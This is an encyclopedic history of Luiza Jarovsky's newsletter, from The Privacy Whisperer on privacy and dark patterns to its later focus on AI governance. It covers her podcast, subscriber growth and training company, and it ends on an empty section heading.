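# The history of Luiza Jarovsky's newsletter, from The Privacy Whisperer to AI governance

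## The Privacy Whisperer, a newsletter about privacy and data protection

The Privacy Whisperer was an email newsletter about privacy that Luiza Jarovsky, a lawyer and data protection researcher in Tel Aviv, started in 2022. It is now called Luiza's Newsletter and covers the legal and ethical problems of artificial intelligence (AI). Jarovsky publishes it on Substack, a platform for email newsletters and paid subscriptions. By mid-2026 Jarovsky reported more than 93,000 subscribers, according to Stackforce's *Luiza Jarovsky, PhD*, a career profile that appears to reproduce Jarovsky's LinkedIn entry.

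Data protection and AI governance overlap. Data protection is the body of law on how organizations may collect and use personal data. Its main statute in the European Union (EU) is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. AI governance is a looser term that covers the laws, policies and internal company rules that direct how people build and use AI, including the EU AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU adopted in 2024. In 2022 Jarovsky was writing about data protection, particularly how apps and websites lead people to give up that protection, because that was the subject of her doctorate.

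### From startup law to dark patterns

Jarovsky graduated in law from the University of São Paulo in 2010 and practised in the city for about six years, mainly for startups. Tel Aviv University's *Luiza Jarovsky* lists a partnership in a São Paulo firm from 2013 to 2016 and a Portuguese-language law book for entrepreneurs that she organized. She then took a master's degree in law and technology at Tel Aviv. In 2016 she won a fellowship in Privacy&Us, short for "Privacy & Usability", an EU-funded doctoral training network. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of funded research, the network planned to train thirteen early-stage researchers to work across disciplines on protecting people from harmful uses of their data while preserving the benefits. The fellowship ran until 2020, and Jarovsky stayed on at Tel Aviv as a doctoral candidate, researching privacy, dark patterns and fairness in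 data protection.

Dark patterns are interface designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, such as sharing more data. The designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2010. In *Manipulation by design*, Trzaskowski cites Jarovsky's 2022 work among later legal research on dark patterns.

In *Dark Patterns in Personal Data Collection*, Jarovsky narrows the term "dark pattern" to privacy, defining it as interface choices that manipulate a person's decisions in ways that harm their privacy and benefit the service. The design must be manipulative, meaning that it exploits cognitive biases (predictable errors of judgement, like the habit of leaving a default setting alone). It must also be malicious. Jarovsky counts any design that leaves the user worse off as malicious, whatever the designer intended, because designers hold so much power over users that they should answer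 for the effect of their work. An app that nudges people towards sharing less falls outside the definition, though Jarovsky has doubts about nudges too.

Jarovsky sorted the examples using an idea from contract law. The Principles of European Contract Law allow a party to avoid a contract if that party's consent was flawed, and she applied four of the grounds for doing so to user interfaces.

| Ground in contract law | Jarovsky's category | One of the examples |
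|---|---|---|
| Threat | Pressure | A running app that shows the user's location to other users and offers no way to hide it |
| Excessive benefit or unfair advantage | Hinder | A cookie banner with "accept all" on one side and dozens of separate switches on the other |
| Mistake | Mislead | A pop-up reading "do not share my data with third parties", with the answers "yes" and "no" |
| Fraud | Misrepresent | A statement that the law requires certain data when it does not |

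Most of the GDPR's detailed principles deal with what a company does with data after collecting them, while dark patterns operate earlier, on the screen where the user agrees to hand them over. The regulation does require consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Jarovsky argues that dark patterns are incompatible with these rules because a manipulated choice is not free. In her reading, the "informed" requirement helps less, because a company can state its identity and purposes in a long text that few people read and then manipulate users on the next screen. Without an agreed definition of dark patterns, regulators also have trouble identifying which designs break the rules.

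Jarovsky proposes fairness as the remedy, a principle that the GDPR names in several articles but never defines. She relies on guidance from the British data protection regulator, under which data obtained by deceiving or misleading people were probably not obtained fairly. She concedes that the GDPR's text does not necessarily support this reading. California had by then gone further, with a law under which agreement obtained through dark patterns is not consent.

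Jarovsky wrote all this for lawyers, but she had already explained the same ideas to a wider public. In December 2021 she wrote *What are Dark Patterns?*, an explainer of about two pages for the German foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung. She opens by asking readers whether they have ever given up when faced with an app's privacy choices, then gives the definition, the four categories and the case for fairness. The newsletter began four months later.

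### The start in April 2022

The April 2022 date comes from the newsletter's Stackforce profile, which uses its current name, Luiza's Newsletter. The profile therefore doesn't show what Jarovsky called the publication in its first weeks, and no copy of the first issue has surfaced to confirm the name or the month.

The newsletter's issue counts are roughly consistent with an April 2022 start, but they don't prove it. Jarovsky gives each issue an edition number. In May 2024, *Weekly analyses and resources on AI Policy & Regulation*, an entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, classed the publication as weekly and counted 104 issues, the latest numbered one being the 96th edition. Counting back 104 weeks from May 2024 gives May 2022, and counting back 96 gives about July. Either count would fit an April start if Jarovsky skipped a few weeks.

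The newsletter's early web address was theprivacywhisperer.com. Jarovsky also used the name for a podcast, whose first episodes were spoken versions of newsletter pieces.

### "I Was On TikTok For 30 Days"

The podcast opened with one of these, about the short-video app TikTok. The podcast directory Chartable dates the episode to 4 December 2022. The written piece is probably some months older. It mentions a letter of 30 June 2022 from TikTok's chief executive, and it treats the EU's Digital Services Act, which entered into force that November, as still to come. The text survives in an unsigned repost, Social Media Means' *Is there a dark side of TikTok?*, whose opening matches the podcast's description almost word for word.

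Jarovsky had opened an account hoping to teach young viewers about privacy, but the advice for creators put her off. To reach an audience, she was supposed to join dance and music trends, add popular soundtracks and filters, keep each video between fifteen seconds and a minute, and catch viewers' attention within the first three seconds. She was also supposed to spend time watching and imitating successful accounts in similar fields, so that the algorithm would learn whom to show her videos to. She concluded that she would have become "one more engine in the addiction machine."

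Jarovsky tried the app as a user for thirty days, with no measurements and nobody to compare against. The large numbers in the piece (over a billion monthly users, children spending 75 minutes a day on the app) come from other sources. Her own observations are about the app's design, and they are the best part of the piece because any reader with a phone could check them.

Jarovsky describes TikTok in the order a new user encounters it. The app opens on the "For You" page, where a video fills nearly the whole screen and starts automatically, with nothing to show how long it will last. TikTok records how many seconds the user spends on each video and uses this to choose the next ones, in a feed that never ends. Jarovsky notes that a hard swipe on Twitter or Facebook carries the user past several posts, while on TikTok it brings up only the company's next choice. There is little room for long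 descriptions or outside links, which might lead people away, and subtitles let them keep watching at work with the sound off. Viewers who tap a song's name see a pulsing button inviting them to use it. This turns viewers into creators, who must then keep watching to know what is in fashion.

Jarovsky explains why people keep scrolling through TikTok by citing intermittent reinforcement, the finding from behavioural psychology that rewards can condition behaviour even when they come only some of the time. Users enjoy some videos and not others, and they keep looking for the next good one. This is plausible, but her only support is a textbook definition and a sociologist's remarks to *Forbes* about little hits of dopamine. She writes as if the brain chemistry of TikTok users were settled, but nothing she cites measured it.

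Jarovsky begins the privacy half of the piece with TikTok's own practices, writing that the company was caught "spying on keystrokes" in 2020. The newspaper passage she quotes in support cites TikTok's privacy policies and terms of service as evidence that it tracks typing rhythms, so the company had disclosed the practice. She also quotes Robert Potter of the security firm Internet 2.0, who said that the app takes more permissions than it needs and, unlike Facebook, keeps asking after a user refuses.

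Jarovsky then shows a screenshot from her own sign-up. A single pop-up asked whether she was over 18 and whether she allowed personalized advertising, and it took one answer for both, so an adult could not confirm her age without also accepting the advertising. Jarovsky calls this a typical dark pattern in data protection, and her doctoral research shows most clearly here. In her academic scheme, the pop-up would belong under "mislead", close to the example of a pop-up whose "yes" could mean either of two things. She does not discuss the law or mention the GDPR anywhere in the piece. A lawyer could have added that a single answer to two questions is hard to reconcile with the requirement that consent be "specific".

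Jarovsky is more careful about China, where TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is based. BuzzFeed News had reported that ByteDance employees in Beijing had accessed American users' data. In the June letter, the chief executive confirmed that some staff in China could access certain data after passing security checks, but denied that the company gave any to the Chinese government. Jarovsky concludes that outsiders cannot know whether this is true. Finally, she worries about children, whose parents post videos of them for likes and who may attract predators.

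The academic paper had already described an app similar to TikTok. In one of its opening stories, Charlie, a shy man, practises funny dances on a new video app and discovers overnight that the default setting has made every clip public. The paper also discusses the bandwagon effect, the tendency to do what everyone else does, and Jarovsky uses the same word for TikTok's trends.

But the newsletter piece uses the term "dark pattern" more broadly than the paper. In the paper, Jarovsky uses it for designs that harm privacy and notes that other dark patterns target money, emotions or attention. For general readers, she also applies it to autoplay and endless scrolling, which mostly take people's time. Lawmakers had made the same connection. The DETOUR Act, an American bill that she describes in the paper, would have banned designs that foster compulsive use by children under 13, including some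 video autoplay.

Jarovsky also trusts adults' choices more in the TikTok piece than in the paper. In the paper, she argues that data protection law should give up the rational chooser of economics and protect "Homo manipulable", a person whose biases leave him or her open to manipulation online. In the TikTok piece, she leaves adults to choose for themselves once they have the facts, and asks for protection mainly for teenagers. "Informed consent is power," she writes, which may conflict with the paper's argument that biases leave people open to manipulation.

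### Defining privacy, and parents who post

On 11 December 2022, a week after the TikTok episode, Jarovsky released an episode on what privacy means. According to its description on Chartable, lawyers, sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and mathematicians each define privacy differently, depending on the context they have in mind. She had needed two definitions for her doctoral work. In 1967, Alan Westin defined privacy as people's control over when, how and to what extent others learn about them. That definition works for ordinary consent but fails when a design has manipulated the user's choice, because the user still formally exercised control. Jarovsky therefore added the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's 1980 definition, which is based on how much access others have to us. Under that definition, a company that tricks users into giving it more data has intruded on their privacy, whatever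 they clicked.

The episode of 9 January 2023 was about "sharenting", the habit some parents have of documenting their children's lives online. Jarovsky had already spent several paragraphs on it in the TikTok piece, arguing that parents trade a child's privacy for likes and that the child may find the result humiliating years later. She also wrote about it in a *Times of Israel* opinion article titled "Your child's privacy is worth more than likes". In *Sharenting*, the Brazilian lawyer and columnist Ronaldo Lemos (2023) took up her point that parents post for their own gratification and urged readers of *Folha de São Paulo* to think twice.

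### The "largest independent" newsletter

The analytics company Piwik PRO introduced Jarovsky in a German author's note as the founder of Implement Privacy, her online training company, and the writer of The Privacy Whisperer, which it called "dem größten unabhängigen Datenschutz-Newsletter" (the largest independent newsletter on data protection). The note accompanies *Privacy compliance in 2023* (Pols, Jarovsky and colleagues, 2023), an article of 19 January 2023 about what new privacy rules meant for marketing.

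The note is unsigned, but contributors usually supply such texts themselves, so the claim is most likely Jarovsky's own, translated by the company. The German text also describes her doctorate as finished, a year before the end date in the Stackforce profile, which looks like a mistake for "Ph.D. researcher". The note gives no subscriber figures for her newsletter or any rival to support "largest", and it does not define "independent". That word presumably excludes newsletters from law firms, companies and professional associations, but readers in 2023 had no way to test the claim because they did not know how many newsletters remained.

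## The change of subject from privacy to AI governance

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request, on 30 November 2022, four days before Jarovsky's podcast opened with the TikTok episode. At first she wrote about ChatGPT as a privacy problem. Her article *ChatGPT and large language models are a privacy ticking bomb* appeared in a British publication on privacy law. It introduces large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, which learn to produce text from large collections of writing. The article is undated, but it mentions that ChatGPT could pass a business school exam, which was news in January 2023.

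### The podcast's guests

After three episodes on her own, Jarovsky turned the podcast into a series of interviews, and their dates are the best record of how her interests changed. The catalogue of *Luiza's Podcast*, its name since 2024, begins on 21 March 2023 with Romain Gauthier, the founder of the privacy technology company Didomi. They discussed running a privacy company and how privacy shows in a product's design. On 19 April she spoke to Gal Ringel, the chief executive of another privacy company, Mine. AI came up as one item on a list, after data mapping (working out what personal data an organization holds, and where).

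In May Jarovsky began asking her guests about AI. Ann Cavoukian invented "privacy by design", the principle that engineers should build privacy protection into a product from the start, and Jarovsky asked her how to think about it in the age of AI. Two weeks later Nita Farahany discussed the privacy of thought, now that devices can read signals from the brain. On 13 June Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna of the Future of Privacy Forum compared how the EU and the United States were regulating AI. That was the first episode about AI law, though Jarovsky was still inviting guests from her own field, privacy.

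Over the summer, Jarovsky alternated between AI and privacy. On 3 July she and the law professor Daniel Solove applied his work on privacy harms to AI. On 23 July the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems talked mostly about enforcing the GDPR: a €1.2 billion fine against Facebook's owner, Meta, the more than 800 cases brought by his organization noyb, and data transfers to the United States. In September Jarovsky moved further from privacy. The law professor Orly Lobel discussed using AI for good, and two weeks later the linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Alex Hanna made the case against AI hype. Bender co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, a well-known critique of large language models.

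An episode on privacy engineering followed in October, and one on robots and online vulnerability in November. In January and February 2024, Jarovsky released episodes on what privacy professionals should expect in 2024 and on dark patterns, both close to the subjects of the newsletter's first year. She did not devote an episode to AI governance as a job until 8 March, with four practitioners as guests. The last episode, on 26 May 2024, was about the EU AI Act. Its guests were a law professor, a journalist who had covered the negotiations, and a researcher who had set up a widely used website on the law.

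Eleven of the fifteen titles in the catalogue mention AI, and six of those also mention privacy. Jarovsky may have reworded some titles later, so the count is only a rough guide. The way she addressed listeners also changed. In January 2024 she recommended an episode to "a privacy professional", in March to anyone "interested in AI", and in May to people interested in "AI governance & compliance".

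The podcast's present catalogue is missing three early solo episodes, on TikTok, the meaning of privacy, and sharenting. They appear in an older listing on Chartable, which contains seventeen episodes up to March 2024. The count is consistent with the removal of three episodes, since seventeen minus three, plus the AI Act episode, makes fifteen. The present catalogue numbers the Gauthier interview as the first episode. Jarovsky had adopted this numbering by late April 2024, but it is unknown when or why she removed the earlier episodes. The podcast now appears to have started in 2023 and to have been about AI almost from the outset.

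### Two editions of the newsletter in 2024

In January 2024, the newsletter was halfway between privacy and AI governance. Jarovsky's *When Generative AI, copyright, and privacy meet*, the 85th edition, opens with a warning that privacy professionals "can't ignore AI-related copyright lawsuits anymore". Her argument is indirect. AI companies train language models on text scraped, or copied in bulk, from the web. If courts restrict scraping to protect copyright, the companies will need other data, some of which will probably be personal, and new data protection problems will follow. Each step is plausible, but the conclusion is only that privacy lawyers might feel the effects later.

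The more direct privacy question in that edition is OpenAI's legal basis for training on personal data. The company relied on "legitimate interest", a ground in the GDPR that lets an organization use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned. Jarovsky calls this a new reading of the rule and says it needs further analysis.

She also defends customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, which had responded to a data breach by blaming them for reusing passwords. Another item criticizes a new Facebook pop-up about saving the links a user opens, because the pop-up had no button for refusing. Jarovsky cites her own classification of dark patterns and counts the pop-up as one. Two of the main items were purely about privacy, and the AI item was for privacy lawyers.

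By June, AI took up more of the newsletter. The 108th edition, *Meta's AI practices*, leads with Meta's use of Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. Jarovsky notes that this also affects people without an account, because their friends post pictures of them. noyb had complained to eleven European regulators, and within ten days the Irish authority announced that Meta had paused the plan in Europe. The edition also covers another noyb complaint about dark patterns in Google's Chrome browser, two academic papers on AI, a report on AI in government, and Hong Kong's guidance on AI and personal data. Jarovsky recommends the Google complaint to "everyone in privacy" and both papers to "everyone in AI". Five months earlier, she had been telling people in privacy why they should care about AI.

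### A new name and a series of descriptions

The Privacy Whisperer became Luiza's Newsletter between January 2023, when Piwik PRO used the old name, and 27 April 2024, when the recommendations page of Techlore Dispatch used the new one. That page listed it beside newsletters on digital rights and the psychology of privacy. On the same day, Apple's page for *Luiza's Podcast* had the new names of both the newsletter and the podcast.

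The edition numbers narrow the date of the name change a little. Jarovsky published the 85th edition around 10 January 2024 and the 108th in the week of 17 June, almost exactly one a week, so the 96th must have appeared in late March. The 96th is the latest edition on the Reletter page from May 2024, which already uses the name Luiza's Newsletter. The page was therefore probably several weeks out of date, and the new name was probably in use by about the end of March. Counting the page's issues back from late March, not May, also gives the reported launch date of April 2022. In the January edition, Jarovsky wrote only "the newsletter", without either name. No announcement of the change has surfaced.

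Jarovsky's podcast notes are a poor guide to when she changed subject because she later edited them. An older version of the notes to the Cavoukian interview describes her as the co-founder of Implement Privacy and "dedicated to privacy research for the last seven years". By 30 May 2024, the notes to *Luiza's Podcast* identified her as chief executive of the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, even on episodes from 2023, before the company had that name. She missed at least one link, which reads luizasnewsletter.com but still leads to theprivacywhisperer.com in a later copy of the notes to the March 2024 episode, *AI Governance*.

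It is therefore safest to date a description of the newsletter by when the page was saved or by the edition it appeared in. Two undated descriptions appear in the 155th edition, Jarovsky's *Principle-Based AI Governance*, and in Sidestack's directory entry, *Luiza's Newsletter*. The edition was online by May 2025, and the directory entry dates from around the same time as the edition, based on their similar subscriber counts. The most recent description, in Reletter's *Luiza's Newsletter*, is from April 2026.

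| Date | Subject of the newsletter, as described | Where |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Privacy (the "largest independent" newsletter on it) | Piwik PRO |
| About March 2024 | "AI Policy & Regulation" | Reletter |
| April 2024 | "tech policy & regulation" | Techlore Dispatch |
| June 2024 | "AI policy & regulation" | Jarovsky, 108th edition |
| By May 2025 | "AI policy, compliance & regulation" | Jarovsky, 155th edition; Sidestack |
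| April 2026 | "AI legal and ethical challenges" and "pro-human policies, rules, and rights" | Reletter |

Jarovsky seems to have hesitated in spring 2024, when she widened the subject from AI to technology in general and then narrowed it again. Every description after the first omits "privacy", though she still covered it. The word "compliance", which means the work of making sure a company follows the rules, suggests that readers needed the newsletter for their jobs. The earlier descriptions name a field, but "pro-human", in the 2026 description, expresses a position.

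### The editions of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 Jarovsky's subjects included the "Ghibli Effect", the craze for using ChatGPT's new image generator to turn photographs into pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. Newsroom America's *Tag* page outlines her work over the following months in dated one-sentence summaries, written in the site's words. On 23 December 2025 she forecast more legal action against AI in 2026, and possibly stricter rules from the EU and American states, despite the industry's efforts to regulate itself.

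On 13 March 2026 she moved from making forecasts to calling for action. She argued that AI was advancing so fast that democratically elected authorities had to make bold regulatory decisions immediately, and that waiting could cause irreversible harm. This position was closer to her academic paper than to the TikTok piece, in which she had trusted informed adults.

Less than four weeks later, Jarovsky praised the government of China, which is not democratically elected. China had issued trial measures for the ethical review of AI technology, and in the subtitle of edition #285 she calls the Chinese approach "more comprehensive, structured, and pragmatic" than anything in the United States or the European Union. Newsroom America softened this to "potentially surpassing" them. Her praise can be consistent with her earlier view, since a country may write orderly rules without letting voters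 choose who writes them. But comprehensive rules may not restrain companies or the state in practice, and a comparison of legal approaches cannot show how well any of them works.

Jarovsky returned to privacy in the next edition, #286, "The AI Wave Reaches Privacy Law", which Reletter dates to about three days after the one on China. She wrote that Japan was the latest country to amend its privacy law to encourage AI development, and warned that by "undoing digital rights" countries might open the way to a wider erosion of fundamental rights. In 2023 she had examined AI as a threat to privacy under existing law, but now she was writing about governments changing the law to make room for AI.

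Jarovsky was right that Japan was loosening its rules for the sake of AI, but her subtitle leaves out the safeguards added in the same package, and "undoing" is too strong a word. The lawyer Takashi Nakazaki explained in *Japan's APPI amendment bill would open narrow lane for some AI uses* that the bill would make some uses of data easier through a new legal category, "statistical processing", while tightening the rules on children's data, facial features and enforcement. In April it was still a bill, which the cabinet had only just approved. Parliament passed it on 10 July 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Eases Privacy Rules to Boost AI Development*, and it is due to take effect within two years of promulgation.

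The other editions from those weeks were about AI companions (chatbots that act as friends or partners) and the social divides created by AI. In May she interviewed the law professor Ifeoma Ajunwa about a proposed federal commission to regulate AI in the United States. In July she covered a leaked call in which the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek assessed China's strengths and weaknesses in AI. Edition #336, on 18 October, was about an MIT paper on what AI agents do when left to explore on their own. These editions offered little advice on cookie banners.

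### Why the subject changed

In the "about" text of *Luiza's Newsletter*, as it stood in April 2026, Jarovsky writes, "Over the past three years, I've been obsessed with ensuring AI is properly governed." Three years before that was spring 2023, when AI was becoming the podcast's main subject, though the match is inexact because she may have written the sentence earlier and left it unchanged. Her reason for this focus is that companies are putting AI everywhere while most people do not know how it will affect them. She does not explain why she stopped presenting herself as a privacy writer.

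One explanation is that Jarovsky hardly had to change subject, because AI raised the questions about data and manipulation that she had studied for her doctorate. For example, noyb complained that Meta's form for objecting to AI training required a login and personal reasons, when one click would have been enough. Such a form would fall under "hinder" in her scheme of dark patterns. By early 2024 she was teaching a course that moved from "dark patterns in privacy" to "dark patterns in AI" and then to the habit of treating chatbots as human. She later hosted a live talk on whether systems like ChatGPT can ever comply with the GDPR. The "about" text lists nineteen problems with AI, including manipulation, surveillance and "privacy invasion".

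But so are unemployment, inequality and environmental damage, which her doctoral work did not deal with. Continuity explains how she came to AI better than why she became so involved in it, and it does not account for the DeepSeek call or the paper on AI agents.

The other explanation is that readers and the training market had moved toward AI governance. In the January 2024 edition, Jarovsky called AI governance one of the year's most promising careers and predicted demand for thousands of specialists, who would work "side-by-side with their privacy peers". She cited one job advertisement, heavy investment in AI and upcoming laws. She stood to gain from the prediction, since she sold training to the people it might persuade. In the same edition, she offered sponsors access to "privacy & AI decision-makers" and reported that the January course on privacy, technology and AI had sold out.

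In June she listed ten job openings under the heading "AI Governance is HIRING". Two of them, at Google and Disney, were for data governance and did not mention AI in their titles. Another was at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The list shows that employers were recruiting, but not how many of her readers wanted such jobs.

The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. Jarovsky was asking her guests about AI by April 2023, when many of them were still privacy specialists and almost a year before she is known to have described the newsletter as being about AI policy. Commercial demand explains this early interest less well than it explains the new label, which appeared in the months when she was urging privacy professionals to consider careers in AI governance and selling them courses on AI.

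## Readership, paid subscriptions and the training company

The newsletter had just over 20,000 subscribers when Jarovsky renamed it after herself in early 2024. By mid-2026 she reported more than four times as many, some of them paying, and she was selling courses on AI governance to its readers.

### Subscriber counts

Every known readership count comes from Jarovsky. She puts a rounded figure in the newsletter's description or her own biography, and other websites copy it. Reletter recorded the earliest count, in the 96th edition: "read by 20,550+ email subscribers in 120+ countries". *Luiza Jarovsky*, an undated profile on Swipe Insight, a site that lists creators by subject, gives a slightly higher figure.

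| Date | Subscribers (at least) | Where |
|---|---|---|
| About late March 2024 | 20,550 | Reletter |
| Spring 2024 | 21,500 | Swipe Insight |
| By 27 April 2024 | 22,500 | Techlore Dispatch |
| Between May and December 2024 | 35,000 | Jarovsky |
| About December 2024 | 41,000 | Sidestack |
| About April 2025 | 58,900 | Jarovsky |
| About May 2025 | 61,000 | Jarovsky |
| Mid-April 2026 | 92,000 | Reletter |
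| By June 2026 | 93,000 | Stackforce |

The date for the 41,000 count is estimated from the 155th edition, which has a similar count. Jarovsky published the 108th edition in mid-June 2024 and the 285th on 7 April 2026, so at a steady pace the 155th would have come out in early December 2024. If so, the 35,000 count must date from between late April and December.

The 96th edition refers to "email subscribers", while the descriptions from 2026 say only "subscribers". The meaning probably did not change, because Substack separates subscribers, who receive a newsletter's posts, from followers, who see only what a writer shares on the platform itself. The number includes both free and paying subscribers, even those who never open the emails.

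If the list started from nothing in April 2022, Jarovsky gained about 850 subscribers a month over the first two years. She gained about 3,000 a month from late April 2024 to May 2025, and about 2,800 a month from then until April 2026. An error of one month in the May 2025 date would shift either of those two rates by 200 or 300, so the difference between them is too small to show a slowdown. Monthly percentage growth did fall by half, from about 8% to just under 4%, because she was adding similar numbers to a much larger list.

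Growth probably sped up during the first of those years. If the December estimate is right, Jarovsky gained about 2,500 subscribers a month until the end of 2024 and nearly 4,000 a month in the first part of 2025.

Subscriber growth may have slowed sharply in spring 2026. At 2,800 a month, Jarovsky would have added about 4,000 subscribers between mid-April and the start of June, but the published figure rose by only 1,000. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual increase could have been almost 2,000. She may also have been slow to update her profile.

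### Two editions a week

Jarovsky published weekly for the newsletter's first two years, then nearly doubled her pace after June 2024 and has roughly kept it up since. She published 177 numbered editions in the 94 weeks between the 108th and the 285th, or 1.9 a week. She published another 51, or 1.8 a week, over just under 28 weeks, ending with edition #336, which Newsroom America dates to 18 October 2026.

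Some of the apparent increase may come from how Jarovsky numbered her posts. In spring 2024 the newsletter had more posts than numbered editions, and Reletter's short list of recent posts included several called "The EU AI Act Lab", reserved for paying subscribers. She may not have numbered these special editions at first, but by April 2026 she was numbering paid editions like any others. Reletter's count of all posts, which avoids this problem, had reached 305 by then, up from 104 two years earlier, which is again close to two a week.

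Around December 2024, according to Sidestack, free subscribers received a weekly newsletter on AI policy and regulation. For $12 a month or $115 a year, paying subscribers also received a second weekly edition, the "AI Governance Professional Edition", which Jarovsky described as her critical analyses of AI compliance and regulation. These are the latest terms on record, and she may have changed them since.

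Sidestack lists the newsletter as having "100+" paying subscribers. One hundred people on the annual plan would bring in $11,500 a year before Substack's 10% share and card fees. One hundred is the minimum, and "100+" could also mean 900. Even 900 would have been only about 2% of the 41,000 people on the list.

By spring 2026 the division between free and paid editions was less clear. Reletter marked the latest four editions, #283 to #286, as paid. Jarovsky had sent them over twelve days, and they included the ones on China's AI ethics rules and Japan's privacy law. If only paying readers could read the full text of each, free subscribers went more than two weeks without a complete edition. But Substack lets writers leave the opening of a paid post open to everyone, or lock a post some time after sending it free, so free subscribers may have received part or all of these editions.

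The most popular of the four, on the social divides created by AI, had 60 likes and four comments after thirteen days. The one on Japan had 16 likes after four days. These numbers are small beside 92,000 subscribers, but people who read by email seldom click through to like a post, and the paywall would have kept others out. The number of readers can't be worked out from likes. Open rates would be a better guide, but Jarovsky's are not public.

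Reletter also recorded the newsletter's rank in two Substack charts, which it did not name. The newsletter ranked 122nd and 203rd in spring 2024, and 115th and 59th two years later. If the charts were the same both times, the newsletter rose in both, regardless of which rank belongs to which chart.

### Where the new readers came from

Growing interest in AI law is the most obvious explanation for the rise. One sign of that interest is that *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, which covers a single law, had more than 33,000 free subscribers, not far behind Jarovsky's 41,000. Sidestack lists it among the newsletters she recommended to her readers, and its author, Risto Uuk, was a guest on her podcast's last episode.

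Jarovsky's list grew more slowly in 2023, although interest in AI was already high. By spring 2024 she was gaining about 2,000 subscribers a month, judging by the difference between the figure in the 96th edition and Techlore's count. The newsletter had taken its new name only a few weeks earlier, so the faster growth probably began while it was still called The Privacy Whisperer.

Many of these readers probably came through LinkedIn. People who work in compliance or want to move into AI governance look for jobs there, and Jarovsky's posts and profile invite them to subscribe. In Stackforce's copy of the profile, the newsletter's entry ends with "Join over 93,000 subscribers who never miss my essays." LinkedIn named her a Top Voice in AI in 2023, a badge it gives to selected contributors, and she displayed the title in her Substack biography through 2024. By April 2026 she had replaced it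 there with her subscriber and course numbers. None of this shows how many readers came from LinkedIn.

Substack's recommendation feature probably brought in others. A writer on the platform can recommend other newsletters, which Substack then suggests to that writer's new subscribers. Techlore Dispatch's April 2024 listing was one such recommendation. Jarovsky recommended Uuk's newsletter and *The GRC Lab*, which helps people build careers in governance, risk and compliance. It is unclear whether either author recommended hers in return, or how many subscribers any recommendation produced.

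The counts are too far apart to show whether her widely cited article on the "Ghibli Effect" caused a jump in readership. The craze began in late March 2025, during what seems to have been the newsletter's fastest period of growth. The count rose by about 2,100 between April and May, which was below the average for that year, so any surge must have come in the roughly four months before the April count. Her other editions and AI news in general could equally have attracted readers in that time.

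The podcast seems to have been a minor factor in the newsletter's growth. Its last episode came out in May 2024, and roughly three quarters of the subscribers reported in 2026 joined after that. The more frequent editions are a more plausible factor, because Jarovsky doubled the pace at around the time growth increased, and readers can forward or share each edition. But she may also have written more because she had more readers, some of whom were paying for a second edition.

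Substack shows writers where their subscribers came from. Jarovsky's figures would help explain much of the newsletter's growth, but she is not known to have published them. The general rise in interest in AI and her own promotion of the newsletter are both plausible causes, and their effects overlap too much to separate by timing alone.

### From Implement Privacy to the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy

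Jarovsky's profile dates her training company to October 2022, six months after the newsletter began. The profile uses the current name, the AI, Tech & Privacy Academy, throughout, but the company was called Implement Privacy until spring 2024. In January 2023, Piwik PRO described it as a platform for online privacy training. By the time of the Swipe Insight profile, it offered "global training on privacy and AI", still under the old name. Like the newsletter, the company covered AI before adding it to its name.

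The company's new name dates from about the second half of May 2024. On 15 May, notes on the app Podcast Addict still described Jarovsky as chief executive of Implement Privacy. By the end of the month, she was using the new name throughout her podcast notes. An app can be slow to pick up changes, and she may have renamed the company some days before editing the notes, so these dates are accurate to within a few weeks at best.

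The business at aitechprivacy.com was almost certainly the same one that had used implementprivacy.com. Jarovsky's profile has one continuous entry for it, with no sign of a second company. In her podcast notes, she kept the wording about her courses and changed only the web address. In one later copy of the notes, the visible address is aitechprivacy.com, but the link still goes to implementprivacy.com. She made the same mistake with the newsletter's old address.

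Unlike the newsletter, the company kept the word "privacy" in its name. This made sense in 2024, because its courses still covered both privacy and AI. That autumn, *Live session with Max Schrems* advertised four-week "bootcamps" on topics where the two meet, with new groups starting in October. The announcement is undated, but its agenda includes regulators' decisions from that summer about X and Meta using people's posts to train AI.

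Jarovsky later promoted a course on AI governance rather than privacy. In *Privacy Challenges in the Age of AI, with Daniel Solove*, which announced a talk about privacy, she recommended her AI Governance Training to people who wanted to learn about the ethical and legal challenges of AI. The course had eight live lessons, fifteen hours in all, and its 20th group was due to start in May. The year was probably 2025, since the talk was about Solove's new book, *On Privacy and Technology*. By June 2026 her profile singled out an "Advanced AI Governance Training".

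Jarovsky reported more than 900 course participants in autumn 2024 and more than 1,400 in April 2026. That works out to about 40 people a month in the company's first two years and fewer than 30 a month afterwards, while the newsletter's list more than doubled. The courses seem to have gained much less than the newsletter from rising interest in AI.

The two totals may not count the same thing, however. The 900 had attended the academy's "live online programs". In Stackforce's copy of her profile, Jarovsky gives 1,400 as the total for all the academy's programmes in one place and for the Advanced AI Governance Training alone in another. If the second is right, the total for all courses would be higher and the slowdown smaller. The first is more likely, because an overall total that included the earlier 900 could be expected to have reached about 1,400 by then.

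### How the three advertised one another

Jarovsky used each of her projects to promote the others. According to the podcast's general description, people who enjoy it "will also like Luiza's Newsletter", and the notes to each episode link first to the newsletter and then to the courses. After the podcast ended, she used live talks the same way. For example, people who came to hear Schrems on AI and the GDPR also read that registration was open for the October bootcamps.

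The newsletter in turn promoted the courses. In spring 2024, Jarovsky's Substack biography began with her position at Implement Privacy. In April 2026, it began with the academy and its 1,400 participants, followed by the newsletter's 92,000 subscribers. The large readership makes her look authoritative as a teacher, and having many former students also makes her look authoritative as a writer.

This arrangement gave Jarovsky a way to earn money from free subscribers, who might take a course even if they never paid for an edition. Podcast listeners could also subscribe or take a course. By April 2026, at most about 1.5% of subscribers had taken a course, a figure that assumes every participant was also a subscriber. Without the course prices, it is impossible to tell whether the courses or the paid subscriptions brought in more money.

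### MineOS as guest and sponsor

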